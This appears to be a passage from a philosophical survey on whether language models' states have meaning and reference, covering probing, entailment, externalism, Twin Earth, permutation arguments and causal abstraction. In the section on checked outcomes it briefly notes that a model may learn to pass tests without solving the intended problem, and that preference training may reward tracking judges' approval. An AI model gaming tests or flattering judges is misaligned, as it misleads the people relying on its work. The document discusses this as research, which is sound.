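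They repeated the experiment with the same grammar but changed the meaning of "not" so that values depended on context. "(not T)" now also turns T into F in the neighbouring part of the sentence. For example, "(T and T)" is true on its own but false in "((not T) or (T and T))". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Next-token model, transparent language | Next-token model, context-dependent language | Fill-in model, transparent language | Fill-in model, context-dependent language |
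|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe that weighs every position | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Choosing T or F, no probe | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Probes on untrained models scored about 50%, so the probes were not simply learning logic themselves. The next-token model had learned from statements of equality alone to evaluate sentences it had never seen. This counts against Bender and Koller, who had argued that no model trained purely on form could complete even "Three plus five equals". Performance fell when values depended on context, but the next-token model still averaged 82.5%, much better than chance. That average is unstable because one of the five probes behind it failed almost completely. A language that isn't strongly transparent may therefore be harder to learn, but not impossible.

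The training data also had to meet a condition that ordinary text does not. Whenever the data contained "a = b", Wu and colleagues added "b = a", "a = a" and "b = b". With none of these additions, the simple probe on the next-token model scored 50.5%. Adding only "a = a" and "b = b" raised the score to 92.7%. People seldom write sentences like "Corgis are Corgis", so a model of English has to learn what "is" means largely without them.

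Wu and colleagues then tested a case where context matters in English. Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space, but someone who doesn't know about his flight can want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space. By contrast, anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. The researchers joined sentences of both kinds with "and", so that a probe could not succeed just by spotting a verb like "wants". Probes on the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT, another early model, scored 50.4% and 51.0%. The researchers found no sign that either model represented the difference, though further experiments suggested that the models could learn it from labelled examples after pretraining. GPT-2 and BERT are tiny by the standards of 2026, so their failure is weak evidence about current models. Later work on a different relation, entailment, found that better language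 models carry more information about meaning.

### Recovering entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat". Entailment is central to conceptual role because it determines what a person can infer from a sentence. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that a language model with perfectly accurate probabilities would contain information about which sentences entail which, provided that the people who wrote the text chose their sentences in a certain way.

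The simplest version of the proof assumes that speakers pick at random among the sentences they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. A speaker who believes n sentences says x and then y with probability 1/n² if she believes both, and with probability 0 otherwise. Similarly, she says x twice with probability 1/n² if she believes x, and with probability 0 otherwise. Averaged over all speakers, p(xy) therefore equals p(xx) exactly when x entails y, meaning that y is true in every situation where x is true. One could use the probabilities of an accurate model to check for entailment, even if the model had been given no information about what either sentence was about.

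Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses a more realistic speaker, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. This speaker prefers sentences that give the listener more information and cost less effort to produce. After "I have two cats", she is unlikely to say "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is more likely. If $ marks the end of a text, x entails y when

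p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. If x entails y, then y adds as little information after x as it would after itself, so the two ratios are equal. The original paper stated that the equation holds only when x entails y, but a later correction noted that it can also hold approximately when the two sentences almost contradict each other.

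The amount of text needed is a serious obstacle. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences by simply counting sentences would take about 10 billion of them, roughly the training data of GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, the figure is about ten million times larger. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it hasn't seen, but training does little to make those estimates accurate for a sentence said twice in a row, because people rarely write that. In an artificial language with seven possible utterances, even a simple model that used only short sequences separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than counting did.

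They also proved, more generally, that any relation between the meanings of sentences can in principle be recovered from text probabilities if every difference in that relation would change the probability of some text. Because this condition is weak, the result supports the idea that text contains a great deal of information about meaning. But the proof gives no method for extracting that information, and for some kinds of speaker there may be no method that a computer could carry out.

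Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the entailment test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled. The test detected entailment well above chance on a range of datasets, and on the general datasets it worked better for models that predicted text more accurately. However, the theory predicted that entailed sentences would be less likely to follow, and they were mostly more likely to. Pairs whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" fitted the original theory better.

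The probable reason is that people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues searched six collections of text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. These made up 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles, whereas the theoretical speaker would produce them at most about 0.001% of the time. Many repeated a point for emphasis. Others summed up or drew a conclusion, as when a restaurant reviewer lists the faults of some oysters and then says they were disappointing. The researchers suggest that people like to state a conclusion after giving the reasons for it, although errors in the models' probabilities could also explain the reversal.

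The reversal is a problem for the closed-system view's method claim, that an interpreter needs only the weights and the text, but not directly for its meaning claim. An interpreter who had only a model's probabilities and trusted the theory would have got most of the answers backwards. The researchers found the right direction by comparing the results with human judgements about entailment. The information was in the model, but reading it correctly required facts about how people write.

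### Whether roles settle what words are about

Equality and entailment are relations between expressions. A model could get all these relations right, and that would still leave open what any expression refers to. The standard objection to conceptual role semantics is that roles determine which inferences to draw but not what the words are about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply this objection even to "and", which seems the easiest case. On a common view, to mean "and" by a word is to follow two rules: from A and B separately, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. They grant this view and accept that a language model follows the rules. But they argue that the rules describe "and" only if A and B stand for things that can be true or false. An electronic AND gate follows the same pattern with voltages, giving a high output only when both inputs are high, but it may be just part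 of an electrical panel and not mean "and".

The pattern doesn't even determine which logical word the gate would stand for. The gate computes "and" if high voltage means true, but "or" if low voltage means true. The transparent form of Wu and colleagues' artificial language has the same ambiguity. Swapping T with F and "and" with "or" throughout leaves every equation in the training data correct. A model could therefore learn all the equations even though nothing in them determines which symbol means "true". A richer set of relations might rule out such swaps, but whether it could ever rule out all of them is a long-standing dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion that a model's "and" means nothing relies on both the example and their earlier argument that models' outputs do not express anything true or false.

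Defenders of conceptual roles reply that many human concepts have no direct link to a referent either. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as concepts that people do not ground directly in perception. This is a good reply to the claim that every meaningful word must be tied to something the speaker has perceived, but it is weaker support for the claim that reference is unnecessary. Nobody has seen a quark, but physicists use the word to refer to a kind of particle, and they could be wrong about what quarks are like. "The king of San Francisco" refers to nobody, but people understand it partly because "San Francisco" refers to a city.

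Piantadosi and Hill also argue that someone who has the right relations can work out what a word refers to. A person who knows what role stamps play can pick out an unfamiliar one. But she does so by noticing that people pay for it and put it on letters, and she can recognise payments and letters when she sees them. For a text-only model, the relations lead only to other internal states.

Defenders could count those contacts with the world as part of the role, as Block does by including perception in his definition. Other philosophers add a separate external factor to the internal role. Either way, a state can be about Paris, but the model and its training data no longer settle what it means. Defenders who keep the role entirely internal, as Rapaport does, have to explain how relations among a model's states could single out one city, or accept that the state people label "Paris" is not about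 Paris.

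## The view that models inherit reference from people and from training

The relations among a model's states do not determine which city, if any, its word "Paris" refers to. Some philosophers look for the answer outside the model, in how people have used the word and in what the training process rewarded. They start from externalism, the view that content depends partly on history, community or surroundings, so that two internally identical systems can mean different things. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for this view in the 1970s, with human speakers in mind.

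### Twin Earth and chains of name use

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, an English speaker and her counterpart on Twin Earth have the same beliefs about the liquid they call "water" and draw the same conclusions from them. Even so, her word refers to H2O and her counterpart's refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids their communities have been talking about.

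Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, hold that scientists discovered that water was H2O and did not change what the word "water" meant. They therefore reject the reply that it meant any clear, drinkable liquid until chemists gave it a narrower meaning. They also describe Putnam's example of someone who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam explains this partly by her deference to experts, since she uses the word for whatever tree they use it for.

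Kripke argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* illustrates the problem with a woman who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Everything she has heard about him is false, but if she then asks whether Obama is still alive, she is asking about Obama. Kripke explained such cases by a chain of use in which parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the person without knowing anything that distinguishes them from others.

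Kripke added the condition that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Much of the dispute about inherited reference is about whether a language model can meet this condition and whether it needs to.

### How a model's "Peano" could refer to Peano

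Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, who is taking a logic class. All he has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. So he refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him describes Gödel. Ants whose trail happened to form the same letters would not refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history, since Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

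Suppose a language model learns from the same sentence and then outputs it. The usual objection is that the model has access only to form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that its inputs are forms with histories of referential use, which can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. The model's "Peano" would then refer to Peano, if the model counts as part of the community.

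Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers. One reason to think it does is that chatbots take part in conversations in fairly ordinary ways. If membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", a model may do well, because it learns connections between words. If membership requires an intention to follow the community's usage, that intention need only be implicit, as a small child's is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have even an implicit intention.

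Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He learns to use it, and when he writes about Peano, most people would presumably agree that he refers to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence that a model belongs to a linguistic community, because Izzy also sends messages like "Get me out of here!", and readers naturally assume that he has wishes and intentions.

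Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain reference in AI systems without appealing to intentions. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, they argue that philosophers should remove the specifically human features from theories of reference before applying them to machines. They draw on Gareth Evans's idea that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the book's principle that a system can denote the object that is the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training. On this view, if most of the information about Peano in the training text traces back to him through colleagues, students and biographers, the model's "Peano" refers to him, even if some of that information is wrong.

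Koch stays closer to Kripke. He assumes that models have no mental states and so cannot intend anything. He thinks the intention Kripke requires serves to keep a speaker's use of a name continuous with earlier uses. She needs it only when she first picks up the name. After that, it is enough that she doesn't decide to use the name differently. Koch argues that a model's design also provides this continuity, because developers build models to use words just as the writers of the training texts did. He extends the argument to words such as "gold", "tiger" and "money", which on his account people can introduce by pointing to examples and applying the word to everything of the same kind.

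The view is weakest on what it means to use a word "just as" the writers did. Pretraining makes a model put "Peano" where writers put it, but a sceptic can grant this and still doubt that copying where a word occurs also copies what it refers to. Some philosophers prefer to avoid the sceptic's conclusion in a different way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are links in human chains of communication, but argues that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch (2025) defends the strategy against that reply's alternative, which draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin.

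### Two models with the same weights

Suppose people on Earth and Twin Earth, before anyone knew chemistry, happened to write the same strings of characters. A developer on each planet later trains a model on those strings, with the same architecture, random starting values and order of texts. If the two developers carry out the same calculations, their models have the same weights, and so compute the same activations and probabilities for any prompt. A probe gives the same reading on both models, and a sparse autoencoder finds the same features, active on the same texts.

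If each model inherits reference from the people who wrote its texts, "water" refers to H2O in one model's outputs and to XYZ in the other's. The two models have identical weights and strings but different contents, so weights and strings do not determine content. An interpreter could not work out which model she had by studying them, and would have to find out which planet the texts came from. A defender of the closed-system view could count each text's origin as part of the training data, but that origin is a fact about the world that the training program never receives.

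The point also holds in ordinary cases. A bundle of letters about a merchant might be a real archive or a novelist's invention. A model trained on the letters would have the same weights either way, but the merchant's name would refer to a person only if the letters were genuine.

A better defence is that the difference never shows up in the outputs, so it cannot help explain them. What the duplicates have in common may be enough for someone who only wants to predict a model's outputs. But someone who wants to know whether the model's claims about the merchant are true has to know which person they are about. Interpreters usually supply such facts without noticing, as when a researcher who labels a feature "water" relies on already knowing what people on Earth drink.

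### Two conditions for referential grounding

A chain of name use explains what a word refers to, but interpretability researchers also want to know what activations represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that an internal state is grounded in a thing if it carries information about that thing, and if selection or learning gave it the function of carrying that information for the system to use. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because people's contact with the world shapes what they write, but the second is harder.

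This view relies on an idea from the philosophy of biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection favoured them for the information they carried about edges.

Without the selection condition, it is hard to explain how a representation could be wrong. Edge-detecting cells also respond to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see sides of a triangle that aren't drawn. If the cells represented whatever makes them respond, they would represent "an edge or a drawing like this one", and their response would be correct. Their response is wrong because their function is to detect edges, and there is no edge where they detect one. A state can even be wrong most of the time.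 An animal that flees from a hundred shadows and one hawk may still have a predator detector, because false alarms harm it less than missing the hawk would.

The selection condition also implies that a model's weights alone do not determine the content of its states. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random initial weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would produce the same outputs, but its states would not have been selected for anything, so they would have no content and its outputs could not be correct or incorrect. They accept this consequence and add that even brief training would begin to give the states functions. This example challenges the closed-system view less than Twin Earth does, because the two models differ in their training data.

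### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term post-training for the stages after pretraining, which include training on people's preferences between answers. They explain how this could ground a model's states with a simplified example in which only factual accuracy counts:

1. Judges compare answers and rank them by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain.
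2. Developers adjust the model's parameters so that the preferred answers become more probable and the others less probable.
3. States that carry information about the relevant facts help the model to produce preferred answers, so training reinforces those states for carrying it.
4. The states thereby acquire the function of carrying that information, which means they can represent the facts correctly or incorrectly.
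5. These states help to cause the model's outputs, so the outputs are about the same facts.

The model doesn't have to be reliable, because its states keep their function even when they fail to perform it, as when the model invents a date.

The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model's internal states have content, when models are already impressive without the procedure. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being grounded are separate matters, since simple organisms can have internal states with content and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without such states.

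A more serious problem is that judges reward what they believe, and they can be mistaken or open to flattery. Training might therefore select states for tracking judges' approval rather than the facts. When judges check answers carefully, they rarely approve false answers or reject true ones, so it is hard to say whether the states were selected for tracking approval or truth. A defender could answer that children also learn words through adults' approval, yet a child's word "dog" means a dog and not "whatever adults call a dog".

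### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough in some domains. People can describe the same state of the world in a vast number of ways. A model could memorise the word sequences, or it could make predictions using internal states that track what the words describe. Tracking takes far fewer parameters, so training tends to favour it. The resulting states would be in the model because they carry information about the world, and so would meet the selection condition.

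Although training rewards only correct tokens, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting tokens is only the proximate function of a model's internal states. The states may also have an ultimate function, such as tracking the facts that make one continuation more likely than another.

Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello, with no explicit information about the rules or the board. Researchers found directions in its activations that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they changed the encoded owner of a disc, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered position.

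Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves and the rules together determine the position on the board, whereas no collection of sentences determines everything about Paris. A defender of the closed-system view can also say that the directions encode a pattern in the transcripts, since the transcripts are the same whether the players used a wooden board or a computer. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pretraining to ground states only in limited domains, where predicting text provides the right kind of learning signal.

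### Images, bodies and checked outcomes

A common suggestion is that a model needs images or a robot body to connect its words to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, because on their account everything depends on what training selects a model's states for. If the argument from post-training works, a model can be grounded without either. They use two systems to argue that images and bodies are not enough:

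- CLIP learned to match images with captions. They doubt that this gave its states any function beyond matching.
- SayCan combines a language model with a robot. The model divides an instruction into steps for the robot to carry out, but its developers did not train it on whether the robot succeeded, so the body added nothing to what the model's states represent.

RT-2 also controls a robot, but its developers trained it to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve goals in the physical world. That training could select internal states because they carry information about the objects the robot handles.

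Coelho Mollo and Millière's doubts about CLIP are hard to reconcile with their argument from pre-training. If tracking what a sentence describes is an efficient way to predict words, tracking what a photograph shows should be an efficient way to match it with a caption. They would need to explain why only the text-trained model acquires states about the world.

The contrast between SayCan and RT-2 suggests that tools can help a model's states meet the information condition, since a model that can search the web or read a thermometer receives information that was not in its training data. But if the weights stay fixed, using the tool does not select those states for any function, so they keep whatever functions earlier training gave them.

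Training on checked outcomes can do more. If a developer runs the programs a model writes and rewards the model when they pass a set of tests, training reinforces states that carry information about what a program will do. The reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, which avoids the problem of flattery, but the model may learn to pass the tests without solving the intended problem. Testing programs also does not give the model's states any new connection to the city of Paris.

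Even if a model were trained on checked outcomes, an interpreter still couldn't tell what its states represent by looking only inside it. If every test gave the same result on Earth and Twin Earth, developers on both planets would give the same rewards and end up with the same weights. But the Earth model's states would have the function of tracking H2O, while the Twin Earth model's would have the function of tracking XYZ.

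### Experiments on linking words to scenes

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a model learns to connect speech with a scene. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations involving young children. The transcripts include notes about what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. The researchers gave each word one token in the notes and an unrelated token in speech, so the models had to learn that the two tokens for "book", for example, were connected.

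To test a model, the researchers gave it a note followed by the start of a remark, such as "I love this". They then measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", which is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the word. The lower the surprisal, the more strongly the model expects the word. They compared notes that mentioned a book with notes that mentioned something else, such as a toy:

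grounding information gain = average surprisal after other notes − average surprisal after matching notes

The test covered 100 common nouns in ten contexts each. The gain grew during training in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It barely grew in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. At first, the gain in transformers and Mamba-2 depended more and more on how often a word's two tokens had appeared in the same stretch of text. That dependence later weakened while the gain kept rising, so co-occurrence alone does not explain the result.

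The researchers also looked for the parts of a transformer responsible. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and some heads in the middle layers carried information from the word in the note to the position just before the spoken word. Late in training, switching these heads off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76. They found a similar but weaker effect when they replaced the notes with photographs.

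In the experiments with transcripts, the "environment" is a series of input tokens. A person observed the scene and typed a note, and the model learned to connect the words used in notes with the words used in speech. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments can be seen as studies of how a model binds symbols to one another. The photographs come from a camera, but they too reach the model as vectors. The experiments reveal a mechanism that lets a model's choice of words depend on a record of a scene. They do not settle what makes the record about that scene, since a Twin Earth duplicate of the model would have the same attention heads.

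### Whether borrowing a word requires an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but object to a principle they call weak deference, which they attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen. It says that a word has its conventional meaning when someone uses it if they acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's example of a woman who names her pet aardvark "Napoleon". She acquired the name from people who used it for the emperor, but she is not talking about the emperor when she calls her pet. They add that a general intention to speak as others do would not settle which meaning of an ambiguous word a speaker has in mind.

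The aardvark is a good counterexample to weak deference as they define it. It is less of a problem for Koch, who doesn't think acquiring a name is enough and also requires the model's use of it to be continuous with earlier uses.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, against Cappelen and Dever, that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has only one vector for the name. If a famous boxer were the dominant causal source of that vector, the model would refer to the boxer even when giving another Muhammad his credit score. However, as with "bat", only the input vector is the same in every context. In later layers, the model's internal state for the name can differ between a credit report and an article about boxing. In the credit report, the dominant source of the information in that state could be the customer's own records.

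### The internalist rejoinder

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy argue that Mandelkern and Linzen's reasoning covers only a narrow class of words, such as proper names and natural kind terms. The histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts rather than to objects one could point at. "Here" and "us" need a speaker with a location and intentions. Baggio and Murphy also doubt that tokens such as "lessness", which one OpenAI tokeniser splits off from "motionlessness", have histories of use.

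Externalists can answer some of these objections. Koch's argument extends to social kinds such as money, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people learn what "democracy" refers to through social practices. The objection about tokens is weak, because words have histories of reference even though the letters that spell them don't. The words "here" and "us" are a more convincing limit on the argument.

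Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that people refer, by using their internal models of the world, and words do not. They think that obviously nothing philosophical would follow if a model learned only from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. An externalist can agree, because the strings might be the same as in ordinary text, but "Peano" would not refer to Peano without a history connecting them to him.

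Baggio and Murphy recognise that if "Peano" in a model's biography of him refers to nobody, as their position implies, readers cannot say that the biography gets facts about him wrong. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be about a subject without referring to it. A summary of research on electrons is about electrons because it would be if a person had written it. Readers can then assess the summary for truth, but its subject depends on how people use the word "electron". Baggio and Murphy's internalism does not support the closed-system view either, because they think models lack the cognitive systems that give human words their meaning.

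### Whether a causal chain makes reference too thin

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models may inherit a derivative kind of reference from human language, but objects that a causal chain alone gives too thin an account of reference. A chain from a model's output through its training text to a city does not explain how the model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, or how it selects the information that matters in a particular conversation.

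Rhee proposes instead that reference works through a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes that lets people converge on the same thing. People judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how they answer questions, draw distinctions and accept corrections, because nobody can inspect another person's mental link to the city. Models lack human perception and memory, but Rhee argues that training turns the traces of these profiles in text into numerical relations spread across a model's weights and activations.

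The history of how people have used the name "Paris" does not tell a researcher which activations to examine. A profile suggests what to look for, such as states that change when the conversation moves from France to Texas. But a profile cannot replace the history. Luke's profile of Peano is little more than one false claim, which fits Gödel better, yet Luke still refers to Peano. The models from Earth and Twin Earth have identical profiles for "water", so a researcher could map every relation in those profiles and still not know which liquid either model's word refers to.

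## Whether internal structure can pick out a single interpretation

According to two arguments from twentieth-century philosophy, many interpretations fit any set of relations equally well. These arguments suggest that, contrary to the closed-system view, a complete record of the relations among a model's internal states, together with the training data, would not be enough to work out what each state is about. A theorem from 2025 raises a similar problem for researchers who intervene on a network as well as observe it.

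### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people can know nothing about the world beyond their own experience except its structure. Someone who hears two notes of different pitch can infer that their causes differ in some way that corresponds to pitch, without knowing what that difference is like in itself. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman objected that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

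Newman began by defining two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, someone could draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although the dots and lines are nothing like the people and their relationships.

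Any collection of objects has, in this sense, the structure of any pattern with the same number of positions. We can assign the objects to the positions however we like, then define a relation by listing the pairs of objects that the pattern connects. So someone who knows only that some relation gives the world a certain structure knows only how many things the world contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that this is damaging because everything else about the structure follows from logic alone, whereas people should have to discover facts about the world by investigation.

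Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that Russell's claim can also be read more generously, as saying that people know how the objects in the world are related to one another but not which objects they are. Read this way, the claim is far from trivial. An interpreter who can examine all the relations among a model's states, but has no independent information about what they stand for, is in a similar position.

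### Putnam's permutation argument

In the 1970s and 1980s, Hilary Putnam used a similar idea to ask what fixes the reference of words. *Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh, 2016) sets out the construction behind his argument. The construction starts with an interpretation that makes all the right sentences true. It then applies a permutation π, a rule that sends each object to an object, with no two going to the same one and none left out. A name that stood for x now stands for π(x), and a relation word that applied to x and y now applies to π(x) and π(y). Exactly the same sentences are true as before, but the words refer to different things.

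Suppose a model has three tokens, X, Y and Z, and one relation, R. X bears R to Y and Z, and Y bears R to Z. In the original interpretation, X, Y and Z stand for Oslo, Berlin and Rome, and R means "is north of". The permutation sends Oslo to Berlin, Berlin to Rome and Rome to Oslo.

| | Original interpretation | After the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| X | Oslo | Berlin |
| Y | Berlin | Rome |
| Z | Rome | Oslo |
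| Pairs to which R applies | Oslo–Berlin, Berlin–Rome, Oslo–Rome | Berlin–Rome, Rome–Oslo, Berlin–Oslo |
| "X bears R to Y" | True, because Oslo–Berlin is a listed pair | True, because Berlin–Rome is a listed pair |
| "Z bears R to X" | False, because Rome–Oslo is not listed | False, because Oslo–Berlin is not listed |
| "Something bears R to both of the others" | True of Oslo | True of Berlin |

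Longer sentences made with "and", "not", "every" and so on get their truth values from simple ones like these, so every sentence keeps its truth value. There are six ways to assign three cities to three tokens, and each has a matching version of R. The version in the table could mean "has more inhabitants than", since Berlin has more inhabitants than Rome, and Rome has more than Oslo. Someone who had only the tokens and their order could not tell whether the order was by latitude or population.

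If R is fixed as "is north of", X must be Oslo, because only Oslo is north of both other cities, and Z must be Rome, because only Rome is north of neither. That leaves Berlin for Y, so only one of the six assignments survives. But nothing in the tokens or their order gave R that meaning. Somebody had to connect R to a direction on the Earth, and the closed-system view denies that such an outside link is necessary.

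More text does not single out one interpretation. Suppose the training data also included "R means north of" and a million sentences about compasses. Those sentences are also tokens, and the same permutation can reinterpret all of them at once. Richer relations can rule out particular swaps, such as exchanging "true" with "false", but they cannot rule out every swap if the relations themselves can be reinterpreted.

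Putnam made the same argument against any theory of what fixes reference, saying that it was "just more theory" and equally open to reinterpretation. Button and Walsh use one of his own examples to explain why many philosophers reject this. If there were exactly as many cats as cherries, a permutation could send every cat to a cherry, and "cat" would then stand for cherries. But cats, not cherries, have the right causal links to people's use of the word. If those links do fix reference, the cherry interpretation is wrong, however anyone reinterprets the word "causation". This is a good reply to Putnam, but it doesn't help the closed-system view, because it relies on a link to actual cats.

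That view is easier to defend for mathematics. Causation cannot explain why "27" refers to 27, and Button and Walsh quote the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's claim that only the relations among numbers matter for arithmetic. If he is right, a model's states for numbers may have everything that a mathematician's thoughts about numbers have.

### When matching two structures has one answer

Sometimes a researcher already has both structures and only wants to know which item in one corresponds to which item in the other, as when translating between two models' vectors without paired examples. The three tokens ordered by R and the three cities ordered by latitude fit together in only one way. Symmetry can allow more than one match. Newman describes four people in a ring, each of whom knows only their two neighbours. A drawing of the ring fits the group in eight ways, since any of the four people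 could go at the top and the others could follow clockwise or anticlockwise. When neither structure has a symmetry of this kind, there is at most one exact match, and finding it requires no outside information.

Finding out what a lone structure is about is a different task, because someone has to choose what to compare it with. X, Y and Z match the cities' latitudes perfectly, but they match the populations perfectly too. Such a coincidence can easily happen with three cities but is very unlikely with three thousand, so a large structure rules out most ordinary rivals. It cannot rule out relations defined by listing pairs, because someone can always choose pairs that fit. A defender of the closed-system view therefore needs a reason to exclude such relations.

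### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Interpretability researchers have more evidence than relations alone, because they can change a network's activations and observe the effects. Many rely on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if its states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much causal abstraction establishes.

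One of their tasks is to look at two pairs of items and say whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair does, and then compares the two. To look for these variables in a network, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as an equally long list of new numbers. They assign some of the new numbers to each variable and test the result with an interchange intervention. With shapes in place of the vectors used in the experiment, it works like this:

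1. Run the network on two circles followed by two stars. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
2. Run it again on a circle and a square followed by two stars, so that the left pair no longer matches.
3. Apply the alignment map to the activations from both runs. Copy the numbers for the left pair from the second run into the first, then reverse the map to get an ordinary activation.
4. Let the network continue from that activation. The algorithm would now answer "no", because only the right pair matches. The test succeeds if the network also answers "no".

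Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of these tests that succeed on inputs not used to train the map. Sutter and colleagues proved that if alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
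- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, the result holds because an activation that is unique to one input carries complete information about that input. A sufficiently complicated map can use this information to compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the reversed map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. One can therefore find any algorithm for the task by choosing the map, much as Newman could find any structure in a large enough collection by choosing the relation.

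*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem to arguments by Putnam and John Searle that physical systems implement computations trivially if the standard for implementation is loose enough. Philosophers had hoped to avoid this by requiring a system's causes and effects to mirror those of the computation. The theorem is a stronger version of the problem, because its alignment maps meet that requirement.

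### What happened with trained and untrained networks

The theorem proves only that suitable alignment maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find them, using maps of increasing power. On the task with two pairs, they used a small three-layer network that was more than 99% accurate. Linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, were much less accurate at the third layer, as though the network no longer held the two variables there in a usable form. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every layer, and the apparent difference between layers vanished. The most powerful maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

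However, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map for one algorithm, which copies the first item and works out everything else in a single step. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information but that the non-linear maps were too small to use it.

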